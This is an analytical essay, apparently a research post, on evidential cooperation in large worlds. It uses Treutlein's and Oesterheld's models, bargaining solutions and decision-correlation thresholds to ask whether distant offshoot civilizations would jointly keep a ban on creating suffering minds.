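Evidential cooperation doesn't require anyone to check what the others did. In *Invitation to comment on a draft on multiverse wide*, a forum post from before the paper came out, Oesterheld compares this to a prisoner's dilemma against a copy. You need to know beforehand that the copy reasons as you do, but you don't have to see its choice.

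For the same reason, an offshoot gains nothing by cheating. When cooperation depends on reputation, an offshoot can benefit from merely looking cooperative. But if A keeps the ban in its cities and breaks it in remote laboratories, that is evidence that other offshoots do the same.

Checking what others did might even make cooperation less likely. Oesterheld cites experiments in which people played a prisoner's dilemma once. They defected 97% of the time when told that the other player had defected, 84% when told that the other had cooperated, and only 63% when told nothing. He notes that this is what one would expect if people treated their own choice as evidence of the other player's, since that evidence is worth little once they know what the other player did, though the standard explanation is that the participants were irrational.

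ECL excludes agents who would never cooperate on these grounds. A cooperator loses nothing by excluding them, because the other cooperators know that the exclusion will never apply to them. This seriously limits ECL as a substitute for the ban, because the minds the ban protects are not parties to the exchange and count only because some offshoot that reasons this way cares about them. If every abolitionist accepted CDT, ECL would give an archivist no reason to spare anyone. Oesterheld accepts that ECL and morality differ on who counts, since young children, animals and philosophers who accept CDT all matter morally but don't cooperate in this way.

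### Treutlein's model

Treutlein turns the argument into a mathematical model. Each agent has a *type*, which specifies its values and its situation. As with the four offshoots earlier, its utility is a sum of separate contributions from each agent's conduct. He also assumes that only types matter, and not which agent has which type. If α is a plan that assigns conduct to every type, its expected utility for an offshoot of type *t* is

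$$EU_t(\alpha) = u_{t,t}(\alpha_t) + (n-1)\sum_{t'} p(t' \mid t)\,u_{t,t'}(\alpha_{t'}).$$

Here *n* is the number of offshoots, *p*(*t*′ | *t*) is the probability that an offshoot of type *t* assigns to any other offshoot being of type *t*′, and *u*ₜ,ₜ′ is the value to type *t* of what one offshoot of type *t*′ does. The first term is the value the offshoot produces for itself, and the second is the value it expects all the others to produce for it.

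Only the second term grows with *n*. With a million offshoots, what an offshoot does for itself is one contribution among a million, which Treutlein points out can be ignored. A purely local profit, such as a profiteer's cheap labor, would appear only in the first term, so even a weak concern for distant suffering can outweigh it when there are enough offshoots.

Now let α be the plan in which each type pursues only its own values, and β a compromise. Ignoring the first term, type *t* gains from the compromise if

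$$\sum_{t'} p(t' \mid t)\,\big[u_{t,t'}(\beta_{t'}) - u_{t,t'}(\alpha_{t'})\big] > 0.$$

This sum includes other offshoots of type *t*, which will also be spending less on what *t* wants. Moving them to the right-hand side gives

$$\sum_{t' \neq t} p(t' \mid t)\,\big[u_{t,t'}(\beta_{t'}) - u_{t,t'}(\alpha_{t'})\big] > p(t \mid t)\,\big[u_{t,t}(\alpha_t) - u_{t,t}(\beta_t)\big].$$

In words, what *t* gains when other types compromise has to exceed what it loses when its own type does, with each weighted by how common *t* thinks those types are. (The summary of Treutlein's paper has α and β the other way round on the left. This looks like a misprint, because his explanation in words agrees with the version here.)

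Suppose a universe contains abolitionists and archivists. Archivists can run their archives on tormented minds. Each archive run this way gives every archivist anywhere an extra 4 and takes 10 from every abolitionist. Each abolitionist can use its spare resources either to relieve the little natural suffering left in its region, which is worth 1 to every abolitionist, or to keep a library, which is worth 6 to every archivist. Under α, archivists break the ban and abolitionists relieve suffering. Under β, archivists obey the ban and abolitionists keep libraries.

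Let *x* be the share of other offshoots that are abolitionists, and suppose everyone agrees on its value. Abolitionists gain if 10(1 – *x*) > *x*, so *x* must be below 10/11, or about 91%. Archivists gain if 6*x* > 4(1 – *x*), so *x* must be above 40%.

| Share of abolitionists | Abolitionist's gain per other offshoot | Archivist's gain per other offshoot | Do both gain? |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20% | +7.8 | –2.0 | No |
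| 50% | +4.5 | +1.0 | Yes |
| 80% | +1.2 | +4.0 | Yes |
| 95% | –0.45 | +5.5 | No |

With 1,000 other offshoots split evenly between archivists and abolitionists, an archivist gives up 4 by observing the ban at home and expects to gain 1,000 from the others' actions. When archivists are too common, each loses more from other archivists' restraint than it gains from the few libraries that abolitionists keep. Different terms might still suit both sides, but both would first have to arrive at the same terms.

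Offshoots may disagree about *x*. An offshoot's own type is some evidence about the others, so each may think its own type is more common. Suppose each believes 65% of the others share its type. The archivist then expects 0.35 × 6 – 0.65 × 4 = –0.5 per offshoot and has no reason to take part, though both types would gain if they agreed on 50%. Treutlein describes differing beliefs as a tax on trade. He thinks the model can represent doubts about whether others reason similarly enough in the same way, as lower probabilities.

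The gains from trade can shrink sharply when each type thinks the other is rare. In one of his examples, two types have equal resources, and each type's goals have diminishing returns, so that *r* units spent on a goal are worth √*r*. If each type thinks that half of the others are of the other type, each should spend half its resources on the other's goals, which leaves both 41% better off than without trade. If each thinks that only a quarter are, they should spend just 10% on each other and gain about 5%. At an eighth, they spend 2% and gain 1%. The gains fall roughly with the square of the estimated share because each type gives less and is also less likely to get help in return. They fall more slowly if returns are logarithmic. Offshoots that assume most others are like themselves might therefore accept the whole argument and still do almost nothing for each other.

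### Many possible equilibria

Even if a compromise would benefit everyone, it isn't obvious that offshoots would stick to it. Game theorists usually look for a Nash equilibrium, in which no player can do better by changing strategy while the others keep theirs. In Treutlein's model, the Nash equilibrium is for every offshoot to pursue only its own values. He therefore uses *dependency equilibria*, which the philosopher Wolfgang Spohn introduced. A dependency equilibrium is a shared belief about how everyone will act, under which every act a player might choose is at least as good for that player as any alternative. A player judges each act by what the others are likely to do, according to that belief, if the player chooses it.

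Armstrong's two self-confirming beliefs both lead to dependency equilibria. In the dilemma where an offshoot gains 1 by breaking the ban and the other loses 10, offshoots that expect to choose alike keep the ban and each get 0, while offshoots that think their choices are independent break it and each get –9. The second outcome is also the Nash equilibrium, consistent with Treutlein's result that a dependency equilibrium with independent choices is always a Nash equilibrium.

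There are many more dependency equilibria. A *folk theorem* shows that a wide range of outcomes can be equilibria. Treutlein generalizes one of Spohn's and proves that any outcome that improves on a Nash equilibrium for everyone is a dependency equilibrium. Suppose A breaks the ban half the time and B nine-tenths of the time. A gets 0.5 – 9 = –8.5 and B gets 0.9 – 5 = –4.1. Both do better than the –9 they get in the Nash equilibrium, so this outcome is a dependency equilibrium. It holds because each believes that if it did anything else, the other would break the ban all the time.

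So the theorem shows that offshoots could keep the ban for these reasons or settle on a far worse equilibrium. Choosing among the equilibria is a bargaining problem that the offshoots have to solve without communicating.

It is also unclear where the shared belief would come from. To know what its own restraint indicates about B, A has to work out what B would conclude, while B is trying to work out the same thing about A. As Treutlein says, A can't settle what each choice would indicate before it starts choosing, because it is already making choices while it works that out. He quotes Max Daniel, who connects this problem with his own skepticism about whether ECL has practical implications for humans. Treutlein replies that people need some beliefs about distant agents even if they can't fully solve the problem. That is reasonable, but it leaves open which beliefs A should have. The founders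 could help by teaching every offshoot to expect the others to match its choice.

### Is the universe large enough?

Oesterheld defends premise 1 against the objection that nobody else may exist by arguing that several theories physicists take seriously for other reasons imply a vast number of civilizations. He quotes the cosmologist Max Tegmark, who wrote in 2003 that a spatially infinite universe was the simplest and most popular model. A universe that expands and collapses forever could contain a different set of civilizations in each cycle. Eternal inflation, a theory of how our universe began, implies that there are many other universes. The many-worlds interpretation of quantum mechanics does too, and informal polls have found that between 10% and 50% of physicists accept it.

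He adds that an agent who is unsure of the universe's size should act as if it is large, because the agent's choice matters much more in a large universe. Suppose A thinks there is a 1% chance of a universe in which its restraint is evidence that 1,000 more civilizations avoid creating suffering, each worth 10 to A. Even if its restraint is no evidence about other civilizations otherwise, keeping the ban has an expected benefit of 0.01 × 1,000 × 10 = 100, and A loses 1 by keeping it. But an offshoot that cared about average welfare across the universe should act as if the universe is small, because it would have more influence in a small one.

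Reasoning like this resembles *Pascal's mugging*, in which a stranger gets you to hand over your wallet by promising an enormous reward that you think very unlikely. Oesterheld argues that ECL is different. If a box holds a million balls, each with an independent 1-in-1,000 chance of being blue, any particular ball is probably not blue, but the box almost certainly contains between 900 and 1,100 blue ones. Many weak correlations can add up to a near-certain effect in the same way, but only if they are mostly independent. The size of the universe affects all of them together, because if it is small, none of the distant cooperators exist. So the reply helps with doubts about whether any particular distant agent resembles A, but not with doubts about whether such agents exist. Those remaining doubts hardly matter if A thinks there is an even chance of a large universe, but if A thinks the chance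 is one in a billion, the Pascal's mugging objection still applies.

Offshoots know that other offshoots exist, so they could avoid the objection by cooperating only with one another, but it isn't clear that they would be justified in doing so. If A's choice is also evidence about what strangers who reason as it does will choose, A has no principled reason to ignore them. Oesterheld warns that agents who look for convenient exclusions should expect others to do the same.

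Including strangers could weaken the ban. The share *x* in the example would then be a share of everyone whose choices correlate with A's. If strangers vastly outnumbered offshoots and only 20% of them minded suffering, archivists would lose from the exchange and have no reason to make it on those terms. If most strangers minded suffering, including them would strengthen the case.

### Infinite totals

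If the universe is infinite and suffering occurs throughout it, the total amount of suffering is infinite whatever A does, even if every offshoot keeps the ban. An agent that compares totals therefore has no reason to prefer keeping the ban.

The usual reply is that this is a problem for everybody. Relieving one person's pain doesn't reduce an infinite total either, and few people conclude that relieving it is pointless. But ECL relies on the universe being large, so its proponents can't treat infinity as a remote possibility. ECL also changes the problem, because A's choice may be evidence about infinitely many other choices. The philosopher Nick Bostrom calls this "class action". Oesterheld is unsure whether it makes the problem harder or is a step toward solving it.

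One approach is to compare ever larger regions. Suppose infinitely many civilizations like A are spread evenly through space, and 80% of them keep the ban if A does, but only 20% if it doesn't. There are infinitely many violations either way. But a sphere containing 1,000 of these civilizations would have about 200 violations if A keeps the ban and 800 if it doesn't, and the difference grows with the sphere. By this standard, keeping the ban is clearly better. The weakness is that proportions in an infinite collection depend on the order of counting. Half of all whole numbers are even if you list them as usual, but only a third are if you list two odd numbers for every even one. Distance provides a natural order within a single space, but not across separate universes.

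If the proportions make sense, Treutlein's condition still holds, because *n* doesn't appear in it. He nevertheless assumes a finite number of agents and finite utilities. He thinks it plausible that solving the problem of infinite totals would leave his conclusions intact, and Oesterheld also expects most of the finite results to hold, but neither has proved this. Treutlein is more worried that agents and their values may vary continuously, which might make it impossible to sort them into a manageable list of types.

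The argument fails under one version of premise 1, modal realism, which is the view that every possible world exists. Everything that could happen would then happen somewhere, whatever anyone decides, and Oesterheld concedes that no action would seem better than any other.

A single civilization has a finite number of offshoots, so sums over them are finite. But an offshoot that cares about suffering everywhere can't avoid infinite sums by considering only the other offshoots, because the suffering elsewhere may already be infinite. It has to care about how much less suffering there would be if it kept the ban, rather than about the total.

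## Whether the compromise would be an absolute ban

Even if the offshoots cooperate, they might not agree on an absolute ban. Archivists don't mind suffering, so their compromise with abolitionists could permit some of it in exchange for something else.

### Everyone has to use the same weights

A compromise is *Pareto optimal* if no change to it would help one party without hurting another. Treutlein asks what offshoots must do to reach one, assuming as before that utilities are sums of contributions from each region. He starts from the economist John Harsanyi's theorem that if a compromise ranks one outcome at least as high as another whenever every party does, then following it amounts to maximizing a weighted sum of the parties' utilities. He adds that all the parties have to use the same weights, because if their weights differ and the trade-offs between their values are smooth, they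 miss some of the gains from trade.

His example of Alice and Bob shows why. In the trade described earlier, Alice spent one unit on Bob's goals and Bob spent three, which left Alice with 11 and Bob with 3.86. If each spends two units on Bob's goals instead, Alice still gets 11, but Bob gets √4 + √4 = 4. In the first trade, Alice stopped helping Bob when giving him one more unit of utility would have reduced hers by about 1.4 units, while Bob kept spending on his own goals until the reduction was about 2.4. In the better trade, both stop when the reduction reaches 2.

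### A price on suffering

Give archivists' values a weight of 1 and abolitionists' values a weight of λ. If an act is worth *b* to archivists and abolitionists count it as a loss of *h*, it increases the weighted sum whenever

$$b > \lambda h.$$

Suffering therefore has a price, and anyone whose project is valuable enough can pay it. Suppose again that archivists can run archives on tormented minds, each of which abolitionists count as a loss of 10. The first one in a region is worth 36 to archivists, the second half as much, the third a third as much, and so on. The best compromise then depends on λ:

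| Weight on abolitionists' values (λ) | Archives each region runs on tormented minds |
|---|---|
| 0.5 | 7 |
| 1 | 3 |
| 2 | 1 |
| 4 | 0 |

At equal weights, the third archive is worth 12, which is more than 10, but the fourth is worth only 9. The offshoots would agree on a quota of three.

Treutlein's point about equal weights implies that even abolitionists should prefer two moderate regions to one that keeps the ban perfectly and one that hardly keeps it. Suppose a lax region uses a weight of 0.5 and runs seven of these archives, while a strict one uses a weight of 4 and runs none. Archivists get about 93 in total and abolitionists lose 70. If the regions ran three archives each, archivists would get 132 and abolitionists would lose only 60.

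At a weight of 4, nobody runs such an archive, but the compromise isn't an absolute ban. An offshoot that discovered a use for tormented minds worth 50 to archivists could still go ahead with it.

### What would rule out every exception

One way to get an absolute ban is to give suffering *lexical* priority, so that no amount of anything else can outweigh it. Other values would then decide only between options that involve equal suffering. Treutlein's model excludes lexical values because it assumes that all utilities are finite. Lexical values would also be hard to include in a compromise because, with any positive weight, they would settle every decision that had even a tiny chance of affecting suffering, which is almost every decision a civilization makes.

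Substitutes that require little sacrifice are more promising. If archivists lost only 2 by running the same archive with painless minds, any λ above 0.2 would rule out tormenting minds. The Center on Long-Term Risk's *Commenting on MSR, Part 2* recommends that cooperators make their projects less harmful to other value systems wherever they can do so with little sacrifice. A founding civilization that wanted the ban to last might therefore do well to work on painless alternatives before anyone leaves.

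If there is a good substitute, offshoots don't need to agree on the weights. Neither an offshoot that uses a weight of 0.5 nor one that uses 40 would run archives on tormented minds. Treutlein's result about unequal weights applies to smooth trade-offs, and he expects slightly different weights to be harmless where the trade-off has a corner. Zero violations is a corner because the number of violations can't be negative.

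The ban might also survive because it is simple. A *focal point*, or Schelling point, is an option that people choose without communicating because each expects the others to choose it. "Never torture" is a better focal point than "run up to three archives per region on tormented minds", because offshoots could agree on the second rule only if they had made the same estimates.

A simple rule also leaves less room for self-deception. *Commenting on MSR, Part 2* warns against "superrationalizing", which means believing that you follow one rule while a different one guides you. An archivist might believe it permits suffering only when the benefits are exceptional, yet judge its own benefits exceptional every time. If so, it should expect other offshoots to do the same.

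Whether an absolute ban would be better depends on how badly offshoots would abuse an exception and on how much weight suffering already has. At equal weights, three archives per region are worth 66 to archivists and −30 to abolitionists, so a ban gives up a net benefit of 36. The ban would do better only if offshoots ran at least eleven per region. When λ is 2, the right number is one per region, and the ban does better once offshoots run four.

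The ban is also open to interpretation. Torture is fairly easy to recognize, but the founders also forbade deliberately creating minds that suffer. It is unclear whether that covers having ordinary children, who will certainly suffer sometimes, or filling an empty planet with wild animals. Offshoots could disagree about these cases and all believe they were keeping the same rule.

### Would they converge on opposing suffering?

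*Commenting on MSR, Part 2* suggests that cooperators follow rough heuristics, because nobody could calculate the full weighted sum. One example is to help other value systems a lot when this requires little sacrifice, and to avoid harming them when the gain would be small. This heuristic would rule out cruelty that brings its perpetrators little benefit, though the post doesn't discuss a ban on suffering. The post also tentatively favors priorities that several value systems share, since people are less likely to make mistakes when they pursue something they already value. Opposition to suffering could be one of these priorities if it is common.

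A more ambitious argument starts from norms instead of trades. An offshoot could stop modeling particular partners and ask what rules nearly any civilization would endorse on reflection, knowing that the others were asking the same thing. Moral philosophers arguably do something like this already. Some writers call the idea acausal normalcy, and expect one widespread norm to be respect for boundaries, such as a person's skin, a fence or a national border. Others should cross these only with consent, so torture clearly breaks the norm.

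One reason civilizations might adopt norms instead of merging all their values into one sum is that merging requires norms too. For example, they would need some protection against any party that exaggerated its preferences to get more weight.

However, an offshoot also has boundaries. When it creates minds inside its own computers, respect for boundaries might protect those minds from the offshoot, or it might protect the offshoot from outsiders who object to what it does there. The norm supports the ban only if the created minds count as having boundaries that their creator must respect. Even then, widespread agreement wouldn't guarantee compliance, because people often violate norms they accept.

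Some offshoots would object to the ban itself. Archivists would want something in return for accepting it. Offshoots that thought wrongdoers deserved to suffer would be harder to satisfy, since no painless substitute could give them what they wanted. If they valued a punishment at 20 and abolitionists counted it as a loss of 10, a compromise that weighted both sides equally would permit it. An offshoot that valued wilderness might accept a ban on torture but insist on creating new ecosystems full of predators and parasites.

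Nobody knows how common such values would be. Oesterheld claims only that we can get at least weak evidence about what distant cooperators want. The Center on Long-Term Risk post warns that if everyone pursues only the most popular projects, people with unusual values can lose out overall. So a ban that most offshoots liked would have to come with some effort to help those it hurt.

### Choosing the terms

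To set the weights in the sum, Oesterheld suggested scaling each party's utilities so that they all have the same variance, a measure of how much is at stake for each. Treutlein objects that this can make a party worse off than if it hadn't cooperated. In his example, one player can give up 1 unit of utility to give another player 3. The second player can't help the first except by avoiding an act that would hurt them both. Their utilities have the same variance, so maximizing the sum requires the gift, and the first player ends up with –1 instead of 0.

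Treutlein prefers to choose the outcome directly, using a *bargaining solution*. A bargaining solution is a rule that selects one outcome given the options and the *disagreement point*, which is what happens if the parties fail to agree. *When Is a Game a Markov Decision Process?* (2026) compares three of these rules. The Nash solution maximizes the product of the parties' gains over the disagreement point. The Kalai–Smorodinsky solution gives each party the same fraction of the most it could have gained. The egalitarian solution makes the smallest gain as large as possible. *Intermittent Strategic Cooperation of Two Selfish Agents on Graphs* (2026) includes a fourth, the utilitarian solution, which maximizes the parties' total gain.

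They can disagree about whether the ban should be absolute. In the trade described earlier, an archivist gave up 4 by keeping the ban, which was worth 10 to an abolitionist. The abolitionist gave up 1 to keep a library worth 6 to the archivist. Now suppose the archivist can also keep the ban partially, giving up any fraction *y* of its violations. If the abolitionist keeps the library, its gain is 10*y* – 1 and the archivist's is 6 – 4*y*. All four rules have the abolitionist keep the library, but they ask for different amounts in return:

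| Solution | Share of violations the archivist gives up | Abolitionist's gain | Archivist's gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| Utilitarian | 100% | 9 | 2 |
| Nash | 80% | 7 | 2.8 |
| Kalai–Smorodinsky | 66% | 5.6 | 3.36 |
| Egalitarian | 50% | 4 | 4 |

Only the utilitarian solution gives a complete ban, and that result depends on an arbitrary choice of units. Tripling every number the archivist assigns wouldn't change its preferences, but breaking the ban would then be worth 12 to the archivist, more than the abolitionist's 10, so the utilitarian solution would favor breaking the ban.

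Hating suffering more doesn't help the abolitionist either. If it counts the archivist's violations as a loss of 100 instead of 10, the archivist gives up 75.5% of them under the Nash solution, which is less than before. The abolitionist now loses very little from the library compared with what it gains, so the archivist can give less in return. Reducing the archivist's loss from keeping the ban works better. If that loss were 3 instead of 4, the Nash solution would be a complete ban.

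Treutlein thinks the Nash solution is the most likely focal point. It follows from a few plausible conditions: nobody should lose by agreeing, no gains should go to waste, and the outcome shouldn't change if the parties are relabeled, the units are changed, or options the parties wouldn't have chosen are removed. He also finds far more papers about it than about its main rival, though he admits that this may be partly due to Nash's fame. Economists also derive it from models of negotiation in which patient bargainers take turns making offers, but this support is indirect because offshoots can't make offers.

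Treutlein also objects that the Kalai–Smorodinsky solution treats players with identical values as one player. If two such players and a third with different values divide a gain of 1, the pair's shared values get half of it under the Kalai–Smorodinsky solution and two-thirds under the Nash solution. Under the Nash solution, then, opposition to suffering would count for more if more offshoots shared it.

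Other civilizations might not share these preferences. *Almost-Nash Sequential Bargaining* (2023) notes that the Kalai–Smorodinsky solution comes from loosening Nash's condition about removing options, and that people in behavioral studies don't always bargain as Nash's model assumes. The Center on Long-Term Risk's *Individually incentivized safe Pareto improvements in open-source bargaining*, which is about negotiations between AI systems, uses the term "bargaining failure" for cases where parties make incompatible demands. Such failures can lead to war between parties that can reach each other. Disconnected offshoots would lose only some of the gains from trade, but that loss could include suffering that a better agreement would have prevented.

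### When threats set the terms

All these calculations assumed that each offshoot would pursue its own values if there were no agreement. But a party can sometimes get better terms by planning to do something worse in that case. Nash also studied a *threat point*, a disagreement point where each party has chosen its fallback to improve the final settlement. *Less Threat-Dependent Bargaining Solutions?? (3/2)* explains how threats enter standard solutions, which derive payoffs from contests between two coalitions. Each coalition tries to maximize its own utility minus the other's, so hurting the other side counts as a gain.

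Suppose the archivist would respond to disagreement by creating and tormenting extra minds, making itself worse off by 1 and the abolitionist worse off by 20. If we measure gains from this fallback, the Nash solution is for the abolitionist to maintain the library and the archivist to follow no part of the ban. The archivist gets 6 and the abolitionist gets –1, so the abolitionist would have been better off not cooperating. The threat works, so the archivist never creates the extra minds, but all the original violations continue. A civilization that reasoned this way would reward distant strangers for being willing to create suffering.

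Treutlein gives a similar example. Without cooperation, two players get 3 each. One of them could threaten an act that would leave the other with –3 and itself with 2. If this threat determines the disagreement point, the Nash solution gives the threatened player 2.5 and the threatener 4.75. Treutlein prints the settlement as 5.5 and 2.75, which are the gains from the threat point. He proves that such a settlement can still be a dependency equilibrium, so the shared beliefs that support cooperation could also support extortion.

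He doesn't think coercion should matter in evidential cooperation, because such cooperation involves no explicit threats. An abolitionist that gave in would be responding to a threat it had only imagined. He also thinks rational agents can reasonably refuse to give in, and if abolitionists reliably refuse, an archivist gains nothing by being willing to carry out a threat. But he admits that threats might matter for the same reason that bargaining does. Offshoots don't bargain explicitly either, and if they can learn what to expect of one another from imagined negotiations, it isn't obvious why they can't learn it from imagined threats. The founders could reduce the danger by teaching every offshoot to ignore threats when working out its terms, though this wouldn't bind strangers.

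### Who might break away

An offshoot doesn't have to cooperate with everyone. The Center on Long-Term Risk post argues that a wider compromise isn't always better, since each additional value system takes a share of everybody's attention. A group might do better by making its own agreement and leaving the others out. A compromise is *coalitionally stable* if no group can make all its members better off by making a separate agreement.

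The Nash solution can fail this test. In one of Treutlein's examples, three players get 3 each without cooperation. Two of them can do a lot for everyone, but the third has little to offer. The Nash solution gives the first two 4.33 each and the third 5.67. The first two could get 5 each by cooperating only with each other, so they have reason to leave.

Treutlein proves that at least one stable outcome always exists if utilities are sums of separate contributions and outsiders don't make threats, though they may form coalitions of their own. But a stable outcome can leave someone worse off than if nobody had cooperated. He illustrates this with another three-player game. In a version applied to the ban, two archivists have separate projects that happen to be harmless, and an abolitionist benefits from that. Without cooperation, the archivists get 5 each and the abolitionist gets 15. If the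 archivists instead worked together on an archive that runs on tormented minds, they would get 8 each and the abolitionist would get 5.

All three could also cooperate, which would give the archivists 6 each and the abolitionist 17. This is better for everyone than no cooperation, but the archivists prefer their 8. No agreement gives them 8 each and the abolitionist at least 15.

Treutlein concludes that "no cooperation" may be the wrong disagreement point. He suggests using the payoff each party could secure if the others made the agreements that were worst for it, excluding threats. In this example, that is 5 for everyone, so the abolitionist would have to bargain as though the archivists were already tormenting minds. He means this to make the bargaining solution stable, but here it doesn't, because the Nash solution starting from 5 each gives the archivists 7 each and the abolitionist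 11, and the archivists can still get 8 by leaving. If they leave, the archive runs on tormented minds, and that outcome is stable.

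## How similar the offshoots must be

An abolitionist and an archivist can reach an agreement only if each one's choice is evidence about the other's, or if each can predict the other. Offshoots start out alike because the same founders shaped them, but no one knows which similarities would survive a million years apart. The arguments for keeping the ban don't all depend on the same similarities.

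### Four kinds of similarity

Two offshoots have similar *decision procedures* if they turn beliefs and goals into choices in similar ways. They are in similar *situations* if they have corresponding options with comparable payoffs. They have similar *information* if they know much the same things, and similar *values* if they want much the same outcomes.

An offshoot's situation, information, values and decision procedure can each change on their own. A new use for tormented minds would change A's situation, and light that left B long ago would change A's information when it arrived. A's values would change if its people stopped minding suffering, and its decision procedure would change if they all adopted causal decision theory (CDT).

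| Argument for keeping the ban | Decision procedure | Situation | Information | Values |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Twin's argument, under evidential decision theory (EDT) | Similar enough for one choice to be evidence of the other | Options must correspond | Neither knows too much about the other, or about what shaped its own choice | Can differ, but each must care about the other's region |
| Twin's argument, under functional decision theory (FDT) | The same function, or close to it | The function must face the same problem | Can differ if the function's output doesn't depend on it | As under EDT |
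| Updateless policy | The same way of choosing a policy | Can differ after departure | The same starting point, whatever each learns later | Each must keep applying the values that favored the policy |
| Agreement by prediction | Can differ | Can differ | Each must know a lot about the other | Can differ |
| Evidential cooperation in large worlds (ECL) | Similar on the question of whether to compromise | Can differ if that question is the same for both | As for the twin's argument under EDT | Must differ enough to leave something to trade |

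It is hardest to say how similar the offshoots must be under FDT, because there is no settled account of how the logical link between exact copies extends to near-copies. *Evidential Cooperation in Large Worlds* does guess that supporters of FDT at least want it to recommend cooperating with a near-copy.

Two offshoots in different situations may disagree about what counts as doing nothing, and therefore about what counts as helping. *Evidential Cooperation in Large Worlds* mentions unpublished work arguing that such differences in situation are severe enough to make ECL irrelevant. The paper presents this conclusion as doubtful, mainly because distant agents probably face the same abstract choice about whether to commit to cooperating, though that reply has its own critics. The ban is less vulnerable to this problem than most compromises because the founders wrote down what it forbids.

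According to *Why I think ECL shouldn't make you update your cause prio*, two offshoots share a decision procedure only if they accept the same decision theory, revise their beliefs in similar ways, and have seen compatible evidence. People easily fall short of this standard. Someone may accept an argument from a friend on a good day and reject it from a stranger on a bad one, so even two versions of the same person, a few days apart, may not decide alike.

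A civilization might be steadier than a person. If millions of people deliberate for centuries, their moods may largely cancel out. But a close vote can still depend on a few people's moods.

### How confident A must be that B is like it

Two agents are *decision-entangled* if each one's choice is evidence about the other's. *What if Alice is uncertain whether she and Bob are decision-entangled?* calculates how likely entanglement must be for cooperation to be worthwhile. The calculation for the ban is as follows.

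Suppose A thinks there is a probability α that B is entangled with it and will certainly choose as it does. Otherwise, B keeps the ban with probability γ, whatever A does. The chance that B keeps the ban is then

$$\alpha + \gamma(1-\alpha) \text{ if A keeps it, and } \gamma(1-\alpha) \text{ if A breaks it.}$$

The difference is α. A 30% chance that B is a perfect match therefore has the same effect as a decision correlation of 0.3. As before, A should keep the ban when α is above *c*/*b*, where *c* is what A loses by keeping the ban and *b* is what A gains from B's restraint.

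A doesn't need to know γ, because breaking the ban gains it the same amount whatever B does. Hofstadter's game was different. Defecting there gained a player $2 against a cooperator but only $1 against a defector, so a player also had to guess what people unlike her would do. For those payoffs, the threshold is

$$\alpha > \frac{1+\gamma}{3+\gamma},$$

which is one-third if the others would all defect and one-half if they would all cooperate.

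### Why offshoots with the same values count against the exchange

The threshold of *c*/*b* suits profiteers, whose cheap labor benefits nobody but themselves. An archivist's calculation is different if it runs archives on tormented minds, because archivists everywhere value those archives. Giving them up is evidence that abolitionists are more likely to keep libraries, which is good for A, but also that other archivists are more likely to give up archives A values, which is bad for A. Breaking the ban is likewise evidence that other archivists are pursuing the values they share with A.

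Suppose *n*ₛ other offshoots share A's values and *n*_d have different ones. A's decision correlation is *r*ₛ with each offshoot that shares its values and *r*_d with each that doesn't. Every offshoot that takes part in the exchange gives up *c* by the standards of its own values and provides *g* to the other side's. Taking part is better for A when

$$n_d\, r_d\, g > c + n_s\, r_s\, c.$$

The left side is what A expects to gain from offshoots with different values. On the right are A's own sacrifice and the sacrifices it should expect from offshoots with the same values. If there are very many offshoots, A's own sacrifice hardly matters. If the two groups are also equally large, their numbers cancel, leaving

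$$\frac{r_d}{r_s} > \frac{c}{g}.$$

With *c* at 1, *g* at 3 and *r*ₛ at 0.9, the correlation with differently valued offshoots has to be above 0.3.

This condition depends only on the ratio of the correlations. Suppose *r*ₛ is 0.009 and *r*_d is 0.004. With a million offshoots in each group, A should expect to gain 12,000 and give up about 9,000, so it should take part. The size of the correlations also matters when there are few offshoots. With only 100 in each group, A should expect to gain 1.2 and give up 1.9, and more than half of that loss would be its own sacrifice.

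A larger universe therefore doesn't by itself make the exchange beneficial, because the losses grow as fast as the gains. *Why I think ECL shouldn't make you update your cause prio* raises the possibility that the gains from ECL could be large even if very few of an agent's counterparts have different values, because the universe holds so many counterparts. But if A has a thousand like-valued counterparts for each differently valued one, and is equally correlated with all of them, the exchange produces a net gain only when *g* is more than a thousand times *c*, however many counterparts there are.

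Values can also overlap without being the same. Finnveden, in *How ECL changes the value of interventions that broadly benefit distant civilizations*, allows for this with a model in which a civilization can either help its own values by *x* units or help those of a random distant civilization by one unit. Let *f* be the average overlap between its values and those of the others, from 0 for none to 1 for complete agreement. Without ECL, it should help itself only if *x* is above *f*. With ECL, the bar rises to

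$$f + (1-f)\frac{b}{a}.$$

Here *a* is its average correlation with other civilizations, weighted by how far their values overlap with its own, and *b* is the average weighted by how far they don't. (This *b* is unrelated to the value of another offshoot's restraint.) Finnveden guesses that *f* is 18% and *b*/*a* is one-third, though he feels "pretty clueless" about *b*/*a*. The bar then rises from 0.18 to about 0.45, which makes helping others roughly two and a half times as important as before. He suspects that more thought would give a multiplier between 1.5 and 10. The calculation leaves out civilizations with purely local values, such as homebodies, because they have no motive to reason this way.

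An agent unsure how far its correlations extend might act as if they extend widely, because more is at stake if they do. But a commenter on Finnveden's post points out that correlations could extend well beyond exact copies and still cover only agents who share most of one's values. The agent would then do best by pursuing those values.

Some offshoots might also have directly opposed values. If an abolitionist cooperates, that may be evidence that sadists somewhere are cooperating with each other to produce more torture, but refusing probably wouldn't help. An abolitionist that refuses because cooperation is bad for its values is following a rule under which sadists should cooperate, since cooperation is good for theirs. The torture would go ahead, and the abolitionist would have given up its own gains from trade.

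### Unequal partners

Finnveden assumes in his model that the others are about as able to help as the agent is. He calls this "a bit shaky" but good enough for a first analysis. The Center on Long-Term Risk lists several ways it could fail. Some value systems are easier to benefit than others. Distant strangers could work out some simple value systems, but others are too parochial for anyone to guess. Agents with different values may also differ in how much they know about everyone else.

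Another difficulty is that the offshoots best correlated with A tend to have little to offer it, while one with something very different to offer has probably also come to think very differently from A.

The trade between archivists and abolitionists is an unequal one. An archivist loses 4 by keeping the ban, which is worth 10 to abolitionists, and an abolitionist loses 1 by keeping a library worth 6 to archivists. Suppose the two groups are equally large, and that archivists value each other's archives, as abolitionists value each other's efforts to relieve suffering. Let ρ be the correlation ratio *r*_d/*r*ₛ, and let archivists give up a fraction *y* of their violations in return for one library from each abolitionist. Archivists gain if 6ρ is more than 4*y*, and abolitionists gain if 10ρ*y* is more than 1, so both gain when

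$$\frac{1}{10\rho} < y < 1.5\rho.$$

| Correlation ratio (ρ) | Violations archivists must give up for abolitionists to gain | Violations archivists can give up and still gain |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | More than 10% | All |
| 0.7 | More than 14% | All |
| 0.5 | More than 20% | Less than 75% |
| 0.3 | More than 33% | Less than 45% |
| 0.25 | More than 40% | Less than 37.5% |

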